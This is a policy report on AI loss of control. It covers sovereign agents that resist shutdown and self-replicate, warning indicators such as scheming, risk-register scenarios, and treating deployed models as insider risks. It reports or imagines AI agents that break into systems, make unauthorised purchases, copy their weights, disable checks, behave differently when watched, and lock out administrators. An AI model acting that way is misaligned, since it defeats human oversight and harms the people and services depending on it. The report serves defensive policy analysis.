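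In autumn 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, a report on AI agents that might support themselves without people. *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI system, summarises the report's main distinction. A persistent agent operates outside human control but still has a fixed goal that it could complete, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the concern as agents that never stop.

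According to Hermes, CNAS researchers assess an AI agent's sovereignty by seven capabilities. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep itself hosted on computers and revise its own goals. It has expanded sovereignty if it can also acquire resources, multiply, coordinate with other agents, resist shutdown and improve itself. The researchers write that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon".

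The two lists of seven overlap on resources, resistance to shutdown and self-improvement. The CNAS researchers' list covers what an agent would need to survive without its developers, while most of the Institute for Security and Technology's indicators concern how a system behaves towards the people in charge of it. The lists roughly correspond to capability and propensity. An analyst would need both, because a model that deceives its testers but cannot pay for a server poses a different problem from one that could survive for years but has never tried to escape.

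The essay *on the loose* calls the agents that broke into Hugging Face rogue but "not truly sovereign", because they did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, as they might have done if they were trying to survive shutdown. It predicts that truly sovereign agents will eventually appear, with no human owner and no single place to switch them off. They might pay for their own computing, sometimes by selling services to people. Only some would also be rogue. An intelligence agency that took this prediction seriously would have to decide whether to watch every sovereign agent or only those that had broken a law, much as it decides which foreign organisations deserve attention.

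Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that language like "rogue" makes AI sound human and obscures other important issues. The word "actor" could similarly lead officials to look for motives and overlook a badly configured test environment. It is still useful shorthand for software that investigators would have to follow as it moved around and obtained money.

Another group of researchers reached the idea of an AI threat actor through work on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could conduct hacking operations with very little human direction. States and criminals have strong reasons to build these agents, so they are primarily a misuse problem. But they could become threat actors themselves if their operators lost control of them through misalignment, sabotage or failures that spread from one agent to another.

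### What the proposals ask agencies to do

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow the intelligence agencies' method but don't assign the agencies a specific role. They want developers to keep monitoring systems after release, and their institute plans to keep tracking the indicators. They hope policymakers will use the levels to decide when to intervene.

Most of the CNAS recommendations, as Hermes reports them, are also directed at other institutions. AI companies would test for sovereign agents under their safety frameworks, and lawmakers would require transparency and incident reports. Congress would make people who release such agents liable for the harm. Government agencies would help developers build shutdown mechanisms and isolated networks for testing.

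CNAS researchers also propose a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, a coalition formed in 2009 to fight a computer worm. The group is an encouraging example of cooperation between competitors, but it left millions of machines infected. It cut the worm off from its controllers by taking over the internet addresses the worm used to receive instructions. A sovereign agent might have no controllers, so targeting its need for computing power and money might work better. That would give cloud companies and banks a larger role than they had in 2009.

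Researchers who study autonomous hacking agents propose four lines of defence that would expand the work of security agencies: slowing the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, protecting likely targets, detecting the agents' activity, and disrupting them by making it harder for them to operate. Detection suits intelligence agencies well because they can already legitimately monitor a foreign cyber unit or criminal gang that might lose control of such an agent. The limits on watching American companies would therefore matter less.

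Analysts could detect an AI agent without knowing whether anyone still controlled it. If they found one moving through hospital networks in several countries, they might trace its code to a foreign military unit. Threats of sanctions might sway the unit's government if the unit were directing the attack, but would achieve little if it had lost control. In that case the unit's help would be valuable, but its government would first have to admit to the operation. The evidence on the victims' networks could be the same in both cases, so an agency would need sources close to the operators to tell them apart. This is a good argument for having analysts who already follow foreign hackers watch for loss of control as well.

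### Measuring the indicators

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, warns in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that policymakers have to act without a shared, practical understanding of what loss of control means. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines the term broadly, to include an AI system that acts contrary to human instructions or beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that could cover a chatbot that gives a refund its owner told it to refuse.

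The seven indicators are easier to work with than a single broad definition, but some are much easier to measure than others. Computer records can show that an agent used a forbidden network, and testers can compare how a model behaves before and after an update. Scheming is harder to measure because the analyst has to infer a hidden goal. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for missing or inconsistent steps in a model's written reasoning, but they also cite research finding that models do not always disclose the reasoning behind their answers. An inconsistency may therefore be only a mistake, and written reasoning without one may still leave something out.

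Analysts would also need to know how many systems were in use. Ten incidents a month is a rate of one per 1,000 agents if 10,000 are in use, but one per 100,000 if a million are. The scale's terms, such as "sporadic" and "widespread", could refer to either the number of incidents or the rate. As companies deploy more agents, the number of incidents could rise even while each agent becomes safer. That might justify a higher level, because the total harm could be growing, but officials should know whether the agents' behaviour or the amount of use had changed.

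### Who would collect the evidence

Several organisations could do part of this monitoring. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for signals intelligence, has taken an important role in the government's voluntary programme for testing AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. An agency that sees only some companies' models cannot tell whether a pattern is widespread, and a company has less reason to volunteer the more it has to hide.

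The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian body, is another candidate for this work. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of CNAS, who later wrote about sovereign agents, gave it advice on the security of AI agents in March 2026. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy may have to evaluate loss-of-control incidents. In Britain, MI5's new AI centre is well placed to combine laboratory tests with secret intelligence.

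A civilian testing body seems better placed to collect most of the indicators. Its staff can examine models with the companies' agreement and publish their methods, so outside researchers can check the results. Intelligence agencies could add what they learn about foreign developers, hacking groups and stolen models. They would also be useful in countries where few people record AI failures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe, for example, an aid programme whose AI system improves delivery times by neglecting people who are hard to reach. In a country at war, nobody might notice for months, so a scale based on reported incidents would give its lowest readings where oversight was weakest.

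### Laboratory results as warning

Laboratory results are often the earliest evidence available, and ignoring them would mean waiting until someone gets hurt. Critics of the tests point out that artificial conditions can exaggerate bad behaviour, but such conditions can also hide it. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being evaluated.

If a government asks every laboratory to search for deception, it will receive more reports of it, even if models have not changed. Researchers have better evidence than the KGB's officers did, because others can repeat their experiments. An agency would still need to record how many tests found nothing, or it could mistake more testing for a growing danger.

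A sign is useful for warning only if it is more common before the event than at other times. Suppose analysts put the chance of a serious loss of control in the coming year at 1 per cent. They expect laboratory reports of deceptive models in 95 per cent of the years before such an event and in 90 per cent of other years, so a new report would raise the chance only to about 1.1 per cent. Suppose they also expect to discover an AI agent that has paid for its own servers for a month in 50 per cent of the years before such an event, but in only 1 per cent of other years. That discovery alone would raise the chance from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent.

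The scale has a weakness at its lower end. Level 0 requires that nobody has observed an indication, even in research, but researchers have been publishing such indications for years. Several findings already point to self-preservation, so the level should never fall below 2 unless analysts agree to disregard old results. Laboratory findings would be more informative if the scale gave weight to change, such as a model succeeding for the first time at a task it would have to perform to survive on its own.

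### Gradual and sudden loss

The scale reflects an expectation that loss of control will develop gradually. Tkeshelashvili told the Institute for Security and Technology that the greatest danger is losing control so slowly that nobody notices. In a gradual loss, incidents would accumulate over months or years, giving officials time to respond at levels 2 and 3.

However, the seven indicators are not well suited to detecting passive loss of control, the slowest kind, because they all describe what AI systems do and passive loss depends largely on what people stop doing. The electricity operator whose engineers retire might never record a case of deception or self-preservation by its AI system. To notice the problem, an assessor would have to ask how many of the system's decisions people still review, how often they overrule it, and whether anyone has recently run the grid by hand. Regulators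 could collect this information more easily than intelligence agencies could, and adding it to the indicators would fill their biggest gap.

A sudden loss of control causes the opposite problem, because the scale could stay at 2 until the day it reached 5. This could happen if a capable agent behaved well until it had an opportunity to escape, or if a new model gained a dangerous ability within a few weeks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge much of this, warning that AI may fail in ways nobody has foreseen, that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that events may move too fast for people to contain them. A drop in reported incidents could also mean that models had become either safer or better at concealment.

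Capability tests offer more hope of warning before a sudden event. Testers could put a new model on an isolated network and see whether it can keep itself running, obtain resources and recover after they shut down one copy. They could treat the model's success as a warning even if no model had done these things outside the laboratory. Cold War analysts similarly counted an enemy's missiles instead of waiting for a launch.

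Such a warning would give officials little idea of when an escape might happen. After a model passed the test, they might remain on alert for years without an escape, and might eventually become as inattentive as Israeli analysts were in October 1973. Capability tests are therefore better suited to triggering specific precautions, such as delaying a model's release or limiting its internet access, than to keeping a whole government on alert.

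## The view that it belongs in national risk registers as a possible emergency

The main argument for adding loss of control to Britain's National Risk Register is that most of the register's entries involve no enemy. It covers floods, reactor accidents and dam collapses as well as terrorist attacks, and planners prepare for these events without being able to predict when they will happen. A department writing an entry only has to describe a plausible emergency, estimate its likelihood and harm, and list what responders would need, whereas an intelligence agency would first have to settle questions about the AI system's intent and the agency's own legal powers.

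The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. Its new entry on "digital resilience failure" is a close precedent for including AI loss of control, because it treats a digital failure with no attacker as an emergency in its own right. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the entry draws on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Officials gave such a failure an impact of 4 out of 5 and a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists the entry beside new ones on cyberattacks against water, police and digital infrastructure.

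But officials added that entry two years after the outage. None of the new risks in the guide concerns loss of control, and AI is still classed as a chronic risk, as it was when Jarvis answered the written question in February.

### How British officials score a risk

The Cabinet Office explained its method in the 2023 edition, and its main steps have not changed. Officials ask experts inside and outside government for candidate risks and keep those that meet the threshold of substantial national damage. A department or agency then takes responsibility for each risk. For loss of control, the obvious choice is the department that keeps the AI Risk Register.

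The lead department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, leaving out highly unlikely variations. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The scenarios give planners a common idea of how bad an event they should be ready for, and are not forecasts.

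Next, officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period. They assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, using data, modelling and expert judgment. For malicious risks, which they assess over two years, they weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. If they treated loss of control as an accident, they would not have to estimate intent.

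The choice of period can change a risk's score. A danger with a 0.3 per cent chance each year has about a 1.5 per cent chance over five years, which scores 3, but only about a 0.6 per cent chance over two years, which scores 2. Officials use the shorter period for malicious risks because such threats can change quickly, and AI also changes quickly. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that continued, the tasks would be about 28 times as long after two years and 4,096 times as long after five. A five-year estimate for loss of control would largely be a guess about systems nobody has built, so a two-year period would be more sensible even if no malicious actor were involved.

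Officials then score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They combine the seven scores into an overall score. The Cabinet Office has published example scales for deaths, casualties and economic cost. The table shows two of them beside the likelihood scale.

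| Score | Likelihood over the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results. Officials then plot each risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Each step up the likelihood scale means an event is roughly five times as likely. The scores also have a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. Lines on the charts show the uncertainty. An entry on loss of control could therefore have a likelihood score and still show that the evidence is poor.

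### What an acute entry sets in motion

Classifying a risk as acute obliges a department to write a scenario, defend its scores and outline the capabilities that responders may need.

The entry then becomes a starting point for local planners. England has 38 local resilience forums and Wales has four, in which the emergency services and other responders plan together. Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. These bodies produce community risk registers. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for instance, uses the national likelihood bands for risks that range from terrorist attacks to contaminated food. With a national entry on loss of control, planners in Staffordshire could ask which of their hospitals and water companies depend on the systems in the scenario.

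Classifying a risk as chronic has far fewer consequences. The UK Government describes its Chronic Risks Analysis as a snapshot that it may not update regularly, although ministers plan a new one before the end of this Parliament. The countermeasures it lists are examples and may not be current policy. The analysis includes a workshop exercise for organisations, in which staff pick several chronic risks, imagine how they might combine, and trace the consequences over 20 years or more. In one example, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe while firms cannot find enough skilled people to defend themselves. This exercise can improve long-term policy, but it will not give a hospital a plan for responding if an AI agent disables its patient records.

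Whenever the register is updated, departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, could worsen acute ones. AI will therefore affect the scores of other entries, such as cyberattacks. This requirement covers AI that worsens another emergency, but not an AI system that causes the emergency itself.

A danger can also appear in both the chronic risk analysis and the register. Climate change is a chronic risk, while the floods and heatwaves it makes more likely are listed in the register as acute risks. Officials could divide loss of control in the same way. The gradual, passive kind belongs in the chronic analysis, which currently omits it, and an agent that escapes and disables a network belongs in the register.

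British officials have begun preparing for that second case. The government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It also plans to look at how organisations could report near misses, and at using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from loss of control.

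If a serious incident with AI agents needs its own emergency response, it meets the Cabinet Office's definition of an acute risk. On that definition, AI's classification as only a chronic risk is out of date. However, the October announcement shows that the government can start preparing without an entry in the risk register, which weakens the claim that an entry is essential.

### The American threshold

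The closest American counterpart to the British register was the Strategic National Risk Assessment. The Department of Homeland Security led it in 2011, with the intelligence agencies and other parts of government, after a presidential directive on national preparedness. Officials looked for the natural, technological or deliberate incidents that posed the greatest threat to homeland security, and set thresholds for what they called a national-level event. An earthquake, flood, hurricane, wildfire or cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses, while a cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion.

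In a 2017 freedom-of-information appeal (*FOIA appeal FEMA 2017 FEFO 00165 20171101*), the appellant complained that officials used the assessment as factual support for their policies although it had never gone through peer, public, stakeholder or congressional review.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research borrowed the higher threshold for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. They use it to separate three degrees of loss of control:

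- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold and is easy to contain. For example, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without permission after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do so, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

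A review of 130 works, done to see what researchers usually mean by "loss of control", found 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | Bounded |
| AI email assistants make Americans more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI systems that run power grids cause long blackouts in the United States and Europe | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
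| Military AI systems draw the United States and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| A security system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| Shutting down a runaway network of automated production causes a depression | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills about 30 per cent of humanity | $120 trillion | Bounded |
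| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |

No scenario fell into the deviation category. Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover minor failures. This advice is sensible for anyone writing a register, but the evidence is weak because researchers who write scenarios tend to choose disasters.

The estimates are rough. For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues assume that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand goes unmet for three months. They multiply the unmet demand by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, an estimate of what long outages cost customers, and get a total of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, although they misprint the lower figure as $0.82 billion. For the virus, they value each life at $50,000, whereas American transport officials use more than $10 million.

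They also plot the scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But they use the same cost estimate for both axes, so the second adds no information. A theft that engineers stop in an hour and a slow failure that costs the same would appear at the same point, even though the difference in how hard they are to stop is central to loss of control.

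The choice of threshold matters more for a register. Suppose an AI system damages part of the power grid and causes $500 million in losses. The 2011 assessment would have counted a flood or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure with the same losses as a national-level event, but the Apollo scheme would class the AI incident as a deviation. The higher threshold suits incidents that affect only data. For physical damage, the $100 million threshold, or about $140 million with the same adjustment for inflation, would be more consistent.

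The bounded category is also too wide for any single emergency plan to cover, since the virus costs 40,000 times as much as the theft. Apollo Research describes the boundaries as approximate and meant to give policymakers a vocabulary, which they do. To write an entry, officials still need to choose a particular event near the lower end.

### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

The upper end of the range is closer to the subject of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act covers human extinction and events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It requires the Department of Homeland Security, working with FEMA, to report every ten years on the risk of such events in the next 30 years, including very unlikely threats. The Act lists emerging technologies among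 the possible sources of intentional or accidental harm, so an AI system could qualify even if no adversary directed it.

RAND's October 2024 assessment was the first result. Its researchers treated AI partly as something that could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. They found the risk from AI much more uncertain than the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, for which scientists have physical evidence of past events. Treating AI this way places it among the gravest dangers but does not give emergency planners a specific event to prepare for.

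The Act also requires Homeland Security and FEMA to follow up by adding an annex on catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans, testing it in an exercise and sending recommendations to Congress. These steps resemble what Britain does after listing a risk as acute, so an AI scenario in the annex could matter more than RAND's chapter on the subject. The ten-year cycle is reasonable for volcanoes but a weakness for AI, since RAND finished its work almost two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

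### A sample entry

An entry in the British risk register for a bounded scenario could build on the earlier example, in which a company tells an agent to keep a cloud service running. The figures are invented for illustration.

The agent finds a security flaw, copies itself to data centres in Britain and three other countries, and blocks the administrators who try to remove it. Hospitals in several regions lose access to patient records for ten days and cancel most planned operations. Two banks cannot process payments reliably. Engineers isolate the affected data centres and rebuild the systems from clean backups. Most services return within three weeks, but investigators are still finding copies abroad three months later.

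| Dimension | Assumed effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 60 deaths and 300 other casualties from delayed treatment | 3 |
| Public behaviour | Widespread anger, and many people withdraw cash | 3 |
| Essential services | Serious disruption to hospitals and payments | 4 |
| Economy | £6 billion in losses | 4 |
| Environment | No significant damage | 0 |
| Security | Police and cyber specialists diverted for weeks | 2 |
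| International relations | Disruption in three other countries | 3 |

The scores for human welfare and the economy follow the published scales, and the others are judgments. The average is 2.7, which would round to a moderate overall impact of 3. But the UK government now says the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which points to 4. That would put the scenario level with digital resilience failure, which is reasonable because the two emergencies would look similar from inside a hospital. The cost, roughly $8 billion, is also well above the Apollo threshold.

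The entry would then list what responders need: the authority to have data centres disconnected, contacts at cloud companies and AI developers who answer at night, and backups that the agent could not have reached. Hospitals would need paper procedures that staff have practised. Someone would also have to decide when it was safe to reconnect, since a single surviving copy of the agent could restart the emergency. Much of this list would be useful even if the scores were wrong.

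### Invented scenarios and missing records

Critics can object that such a scenario is arbitrary. If engineers regained control within a day, with five deaths and £500 million in losses, the human welfare score would fall to 1 and the economic score to 3. If the emergency lasted two months, with 1,100 deaths and £20 billion in losses, both would rise to 5. An official who wanted to move the scenario up or down the matrix could do so by changing a few assumptions.

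Published scenarios have the same problem. For a scenario in which a security system locks out administrators, Stix and colleagues estimate the damage by imagining that a hurricane had hit the whole United States. They get $1.28 trillion using the effects of Hurricane Sandy and $25.4 trillion, almost 20 times as much, using those of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico.

Every worst-case scenario depends on choices like these. A pandemic scenario might assume that half the population falls ill, and hospitals can use that figure to work out how many beds and staff they would need, even if it proves wrong. The Cabinet Office also allows several scenarios for one risk if their impacts differ substantially, so a department could describe a loss of control that lasts a day and another that lasts two months. The greater danger is that planners prepare for the details of the chosen scenario and neglect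 other possibilities, which is a common criticism of Britain's plans for pandemic influenza.

The lack of a base rate, already a difficulty for intelligence analysts, is a harder problem. The register does include other very rare events. In 2023, officials put the chance of a large accidental release of toxic chemicals from an industrial site below 0.2 per cent over five years. Engineers can support such an estimate with records of how often valves and alarms fail, but there is much less information about how often AI agents try to get around restrictions.

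Records of near misses could help officials estimate the likelihood of an emergency. Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported incidents that summer in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. With regular reporting, officials could estimate how often agents break out of their restrictions and how often people stop them in time. They would still have to judge how likely a small failure is to grow into a national emergency. For now, an honest register entry would have a low confidence rating and a wide uncertainty range.

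A further objection is that the entry would be redundant. The Cabinet Office already plans for consequences that many emergencies share, and hospitals already prepare to work without computers. The office's own rule is a fair test. It allows an additional scenario when the event would require significantly different planning. After a faulty software update, technicians can repair one machine at a time without worrying that something will undo their repairs. In the sample scenario, they would have to assume that the AI could take over repaired machines again, that activity logs might be false, and that their usual AI repair tools might be compromised. That seems different enough to justify an entry.

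### Dangers too extreme for the scale

The British method is least suited to the outcomes that most worry some AI researchers, such as human extinction. Planners discard highly unlikely variations before they write a scenario, so extinction would probably never reach the matrix. If it did, the scale could not distinguish it from a far smaller disaster, because an event with 1,100 deaths already gets the highest score for fatalities.

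In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee argued that the government paid too little attention to unlikely but extreme events and did not look far enough ahead. The Cabinet Office drew on the inquiry when it revised its method, and extended the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years. But it kept the reasonable worst case and moved chronic risks out of the register.

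Adding more levels to the impact scale would make the matrix more accurate without giving local planners much more to do. Counties can't prepare for the end of humanity by stockpiling supplies, and an emergency response might be too late by the time an AI system was close to causing it. For strict loss of control, nearly all the useful work is prevention: testing models, limiting what they can access and, if necessary, delaying their release. An assessment like the one Congress ordered in 2022 is a better place to consider that danger, because it has to include unlikely threats and can cover the decades ahead.

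## The view that deployed AI systems are an insider risk

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the American advocacy group AI Policy Network, argues that any agency or contractor that gives a model access to sensitive networks should regard it as a possible insider risk. Government departments already decide who may see secret files and monitor what those people do with them, and Apollo wants them to treat AI systems in a similar way.

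### Harm without intent

The US government's 2012 insider threat policy covers insiders who use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The harm can come from spying, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, or the loss of a department's resources or capabilities. Pistillo and colleagues reduce this to two elements, authorised access and an action that can damage national security.

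*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts employees as insider threats even if they are only careless. Its examples include employees who ignore reminders to install security updates, and those who mistype an address and email a sensitive document to a competitor.

Suppose an AI agent handling supply requests on a military network is told to clear a backlog. It switches off a check that slows approvals, and as a result a secret delivery schedule goes to an unauthorized contractor. Under the capability and intent test, analysts would have to ask whether the agent was hostile. An insider-risk officer would only have to establish that the agent had access and that its action disclosed the schedule. The legal limits on watching American companies also matter less, because the department is monitoring its own network.

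Pistillo and colleagues match AI behaviour seen in laboratory tests to existing categories of insider harm. A model that secretly reports classified information to a journalist would be leaking it, and one that tampers with a task could be committing sabotage. If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, that might count as theft of government or contractor property. They accept that models may not behave this way in ordinary use. But weak evidence can justify precautions, since departments vet every employee who handles secrets even though very few turn out to be spies.

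### Persons and personnel

Most of the official definitions assume that an insider is human.

| Text | Applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| National Insider Threat Policy, 2012 | Federal departments and agencies | An insider who uses "her/his authorized access" |
| Department of Defense Instruction 5205.16, 2014 | Defense Department | "A person" |
| Section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act | Defense Department | "A person" |
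| Industrial security manual (NISPOM), 2021 | Contractors with access to classified information | "Personnel" |
| CISA's general definition | Any organisation | "Any person" with access to its resources or knowledge of them |

CISA also lists contractors and vendors as third-party threats, so an engineer an AI company sends to work at the Pentagon can be an insider, but the model the engineer installs is not one.

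CISA's September 2026 revision of its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, the first since 2020, did not close the gap. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI concerns people who use it to deceive employees. Rex Booth of SailPoint, which sells software for managing access, told SecureWorld that AI agents now count as insiders. He added that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account.

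Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may be a greater risk than people because insider programmes don't cover them. Models face other checks, however, so the gap in oversight is narrower than the memorandum implies. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work only after months of security testing. The gap still matters if that testing focused more on how an outsider could break in than on how the model might misuse its own access.

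Each definition could easily be extended to include AI systems, but the programmes would be harder to adapt because they rely on knowledge of human behaviour. Mascellino reported in *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (2026) that the revised guide aims to teach employees the behavioural signs of a risky colleague. CISA's examples of motives include resentment over a missed promotion or bonus, which would not help employees identify a misaligned model.

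### AI on American defence networks

On 1 May 2026 the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The announcement did not specify when the models would be available.

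AI was already in use on classified networks. The software company Palantir included Anthropic's Claude in the tools it supplied for Maven, a system the military uses to analyse data and find targets. The National Security Agency was reportedly using another Anthropic model, Mythos, to search for weaknesses in computer networks.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which opened in December 2025. The following September, a senior official, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million used generative AI almost daily. Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) that the department planned to extend the most advanced models to its secret and top secret networks and its even more tightly restricted special access programmes. A day later, Graham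 reported a higher figure from another official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The two counts are hard to reconcile, but both suggest that most of the workforce has tried the platform.

Insider risk depends more on what the models are allowed to do than on how many people use them, and the public evidence on what they are allowed to do is mixed. The War Department says its staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these agents may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said they could not build agents with GenAI.mil and that it could not work inside an email inbox.

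Some planned uses would give AI more responsibility. In October the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to manage classification and handle sensitive information (Lawrence, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). If such a system wrongly marked a secret document as unclassified, staff could disclose it without breaking any rules.

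### Vetting a model

Pistillo and colleagues want to take the insider-risk measures that departments already use for people and adapt them to AI systems. The AI measures roughly correspond to the ones for people, although Pistillo and colleagues don't pair every item.

| For people | Proposed for AI models |
|---|---|
| Officials judge applicants for classified access against common guidelines | Testers try to provoke harmful behaviour under the conditions of the intended job |
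| Departments vet staff continuously and monitor activity on classified networks | Departments monitor models throughout their use, and report and block harmful actions |
| Colleagues and managers intervene when someone seems to be heading towards a harmful act | Further controls limit the damage if a model gets past testing and monitoring |
| Officials suspend or revoke a clearance | Set behaviours disqualify a model, leading to containment, loss of permissions and a formal review |

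A department would keep checking a model's reliability after buying it, much as it keeps vetting an employee after granting a clearance. Apollo's business is testing AI models, so it could benefit if the government followed this advice.

The memorandum leaves the disqualifying behaviours for a future programme to define, which may be the hardest part. A person can lose a clearance for one deliberate lie to investigators. If models give false accounts of their work once in 10,000 tasks, a rule that strict would probably exclude all of them, while a looser one would allow some deception on classified networks. Officials would have to set limits based on how often a behaviour occurs and how much damage it could do. The limits could be looser for a model that drafts emails than for one that helps choose targets.

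### Nadella's argument for companies

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a related case in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. He pointed out that engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He wanted companies to assume that any model might be compromised and to contain it from the start.

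Nadella would put the controls outside the model, following a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that limit it. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. No model should check its own work or be the only one an important result depends on. Models can check one another, but he warned that a company could end up with one opaque system monitoring another.

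Nadella's seven principles also include promptly disclosing failures to the people affected, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). The Apollo memorandum recommends reporting a model's harmful actions but does not propose telling outsiders.

Pistillo and colleagues start from misalignment, but Nadella explicitly sets alignment aside. His argument would hold even if every model had the goals its developers intended, because models make mistakes and attackers can take them over. Sceptics such as LeCun, who blames recent incidents on badly designed containment, could accept this argument without believing that AI systems will ever try to escape. The advice is sound, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in it because it sells tools for managing identities and permissions.

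Nadella insists that a developer's assurances do not relieve its customers of responsibility. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had emphasised that AI companies must protect their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). Both can be right, but an insider programme only makes sense if the department also does its own checking.

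### How similar the two risks are

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. This is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked list of informants endangers the same people whether a person or an AI model leaks it, but it is less accurate as a description of how often harm occurs and how a department can prevent it.

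One difference is that a department can run many copies of the same model. Suppose it employs 1,000 clerks, and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a file in a given year. It should expect about one leak a year and would almost never have ten. If it replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of one model, there might instead be a 0.1 per cent chance each year that some event triggers a shared flaw that makes every copy leak a file. The long-run average is still one leak a year, but about one year in 1,000 would have 1,000 leaks and the rest would have none, so years without a leak would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

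Copies also have the advantage that testing one provides information about others with similar instructions and tools, whereas vetting one clerk reveals nothing about the next. Using models from several companies reduces the risk of a shared failure, although models trained on similar data may have similar flaws. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers, mainly because Michael thought it was a mistake to depend on one model that might fall behind its competitors.

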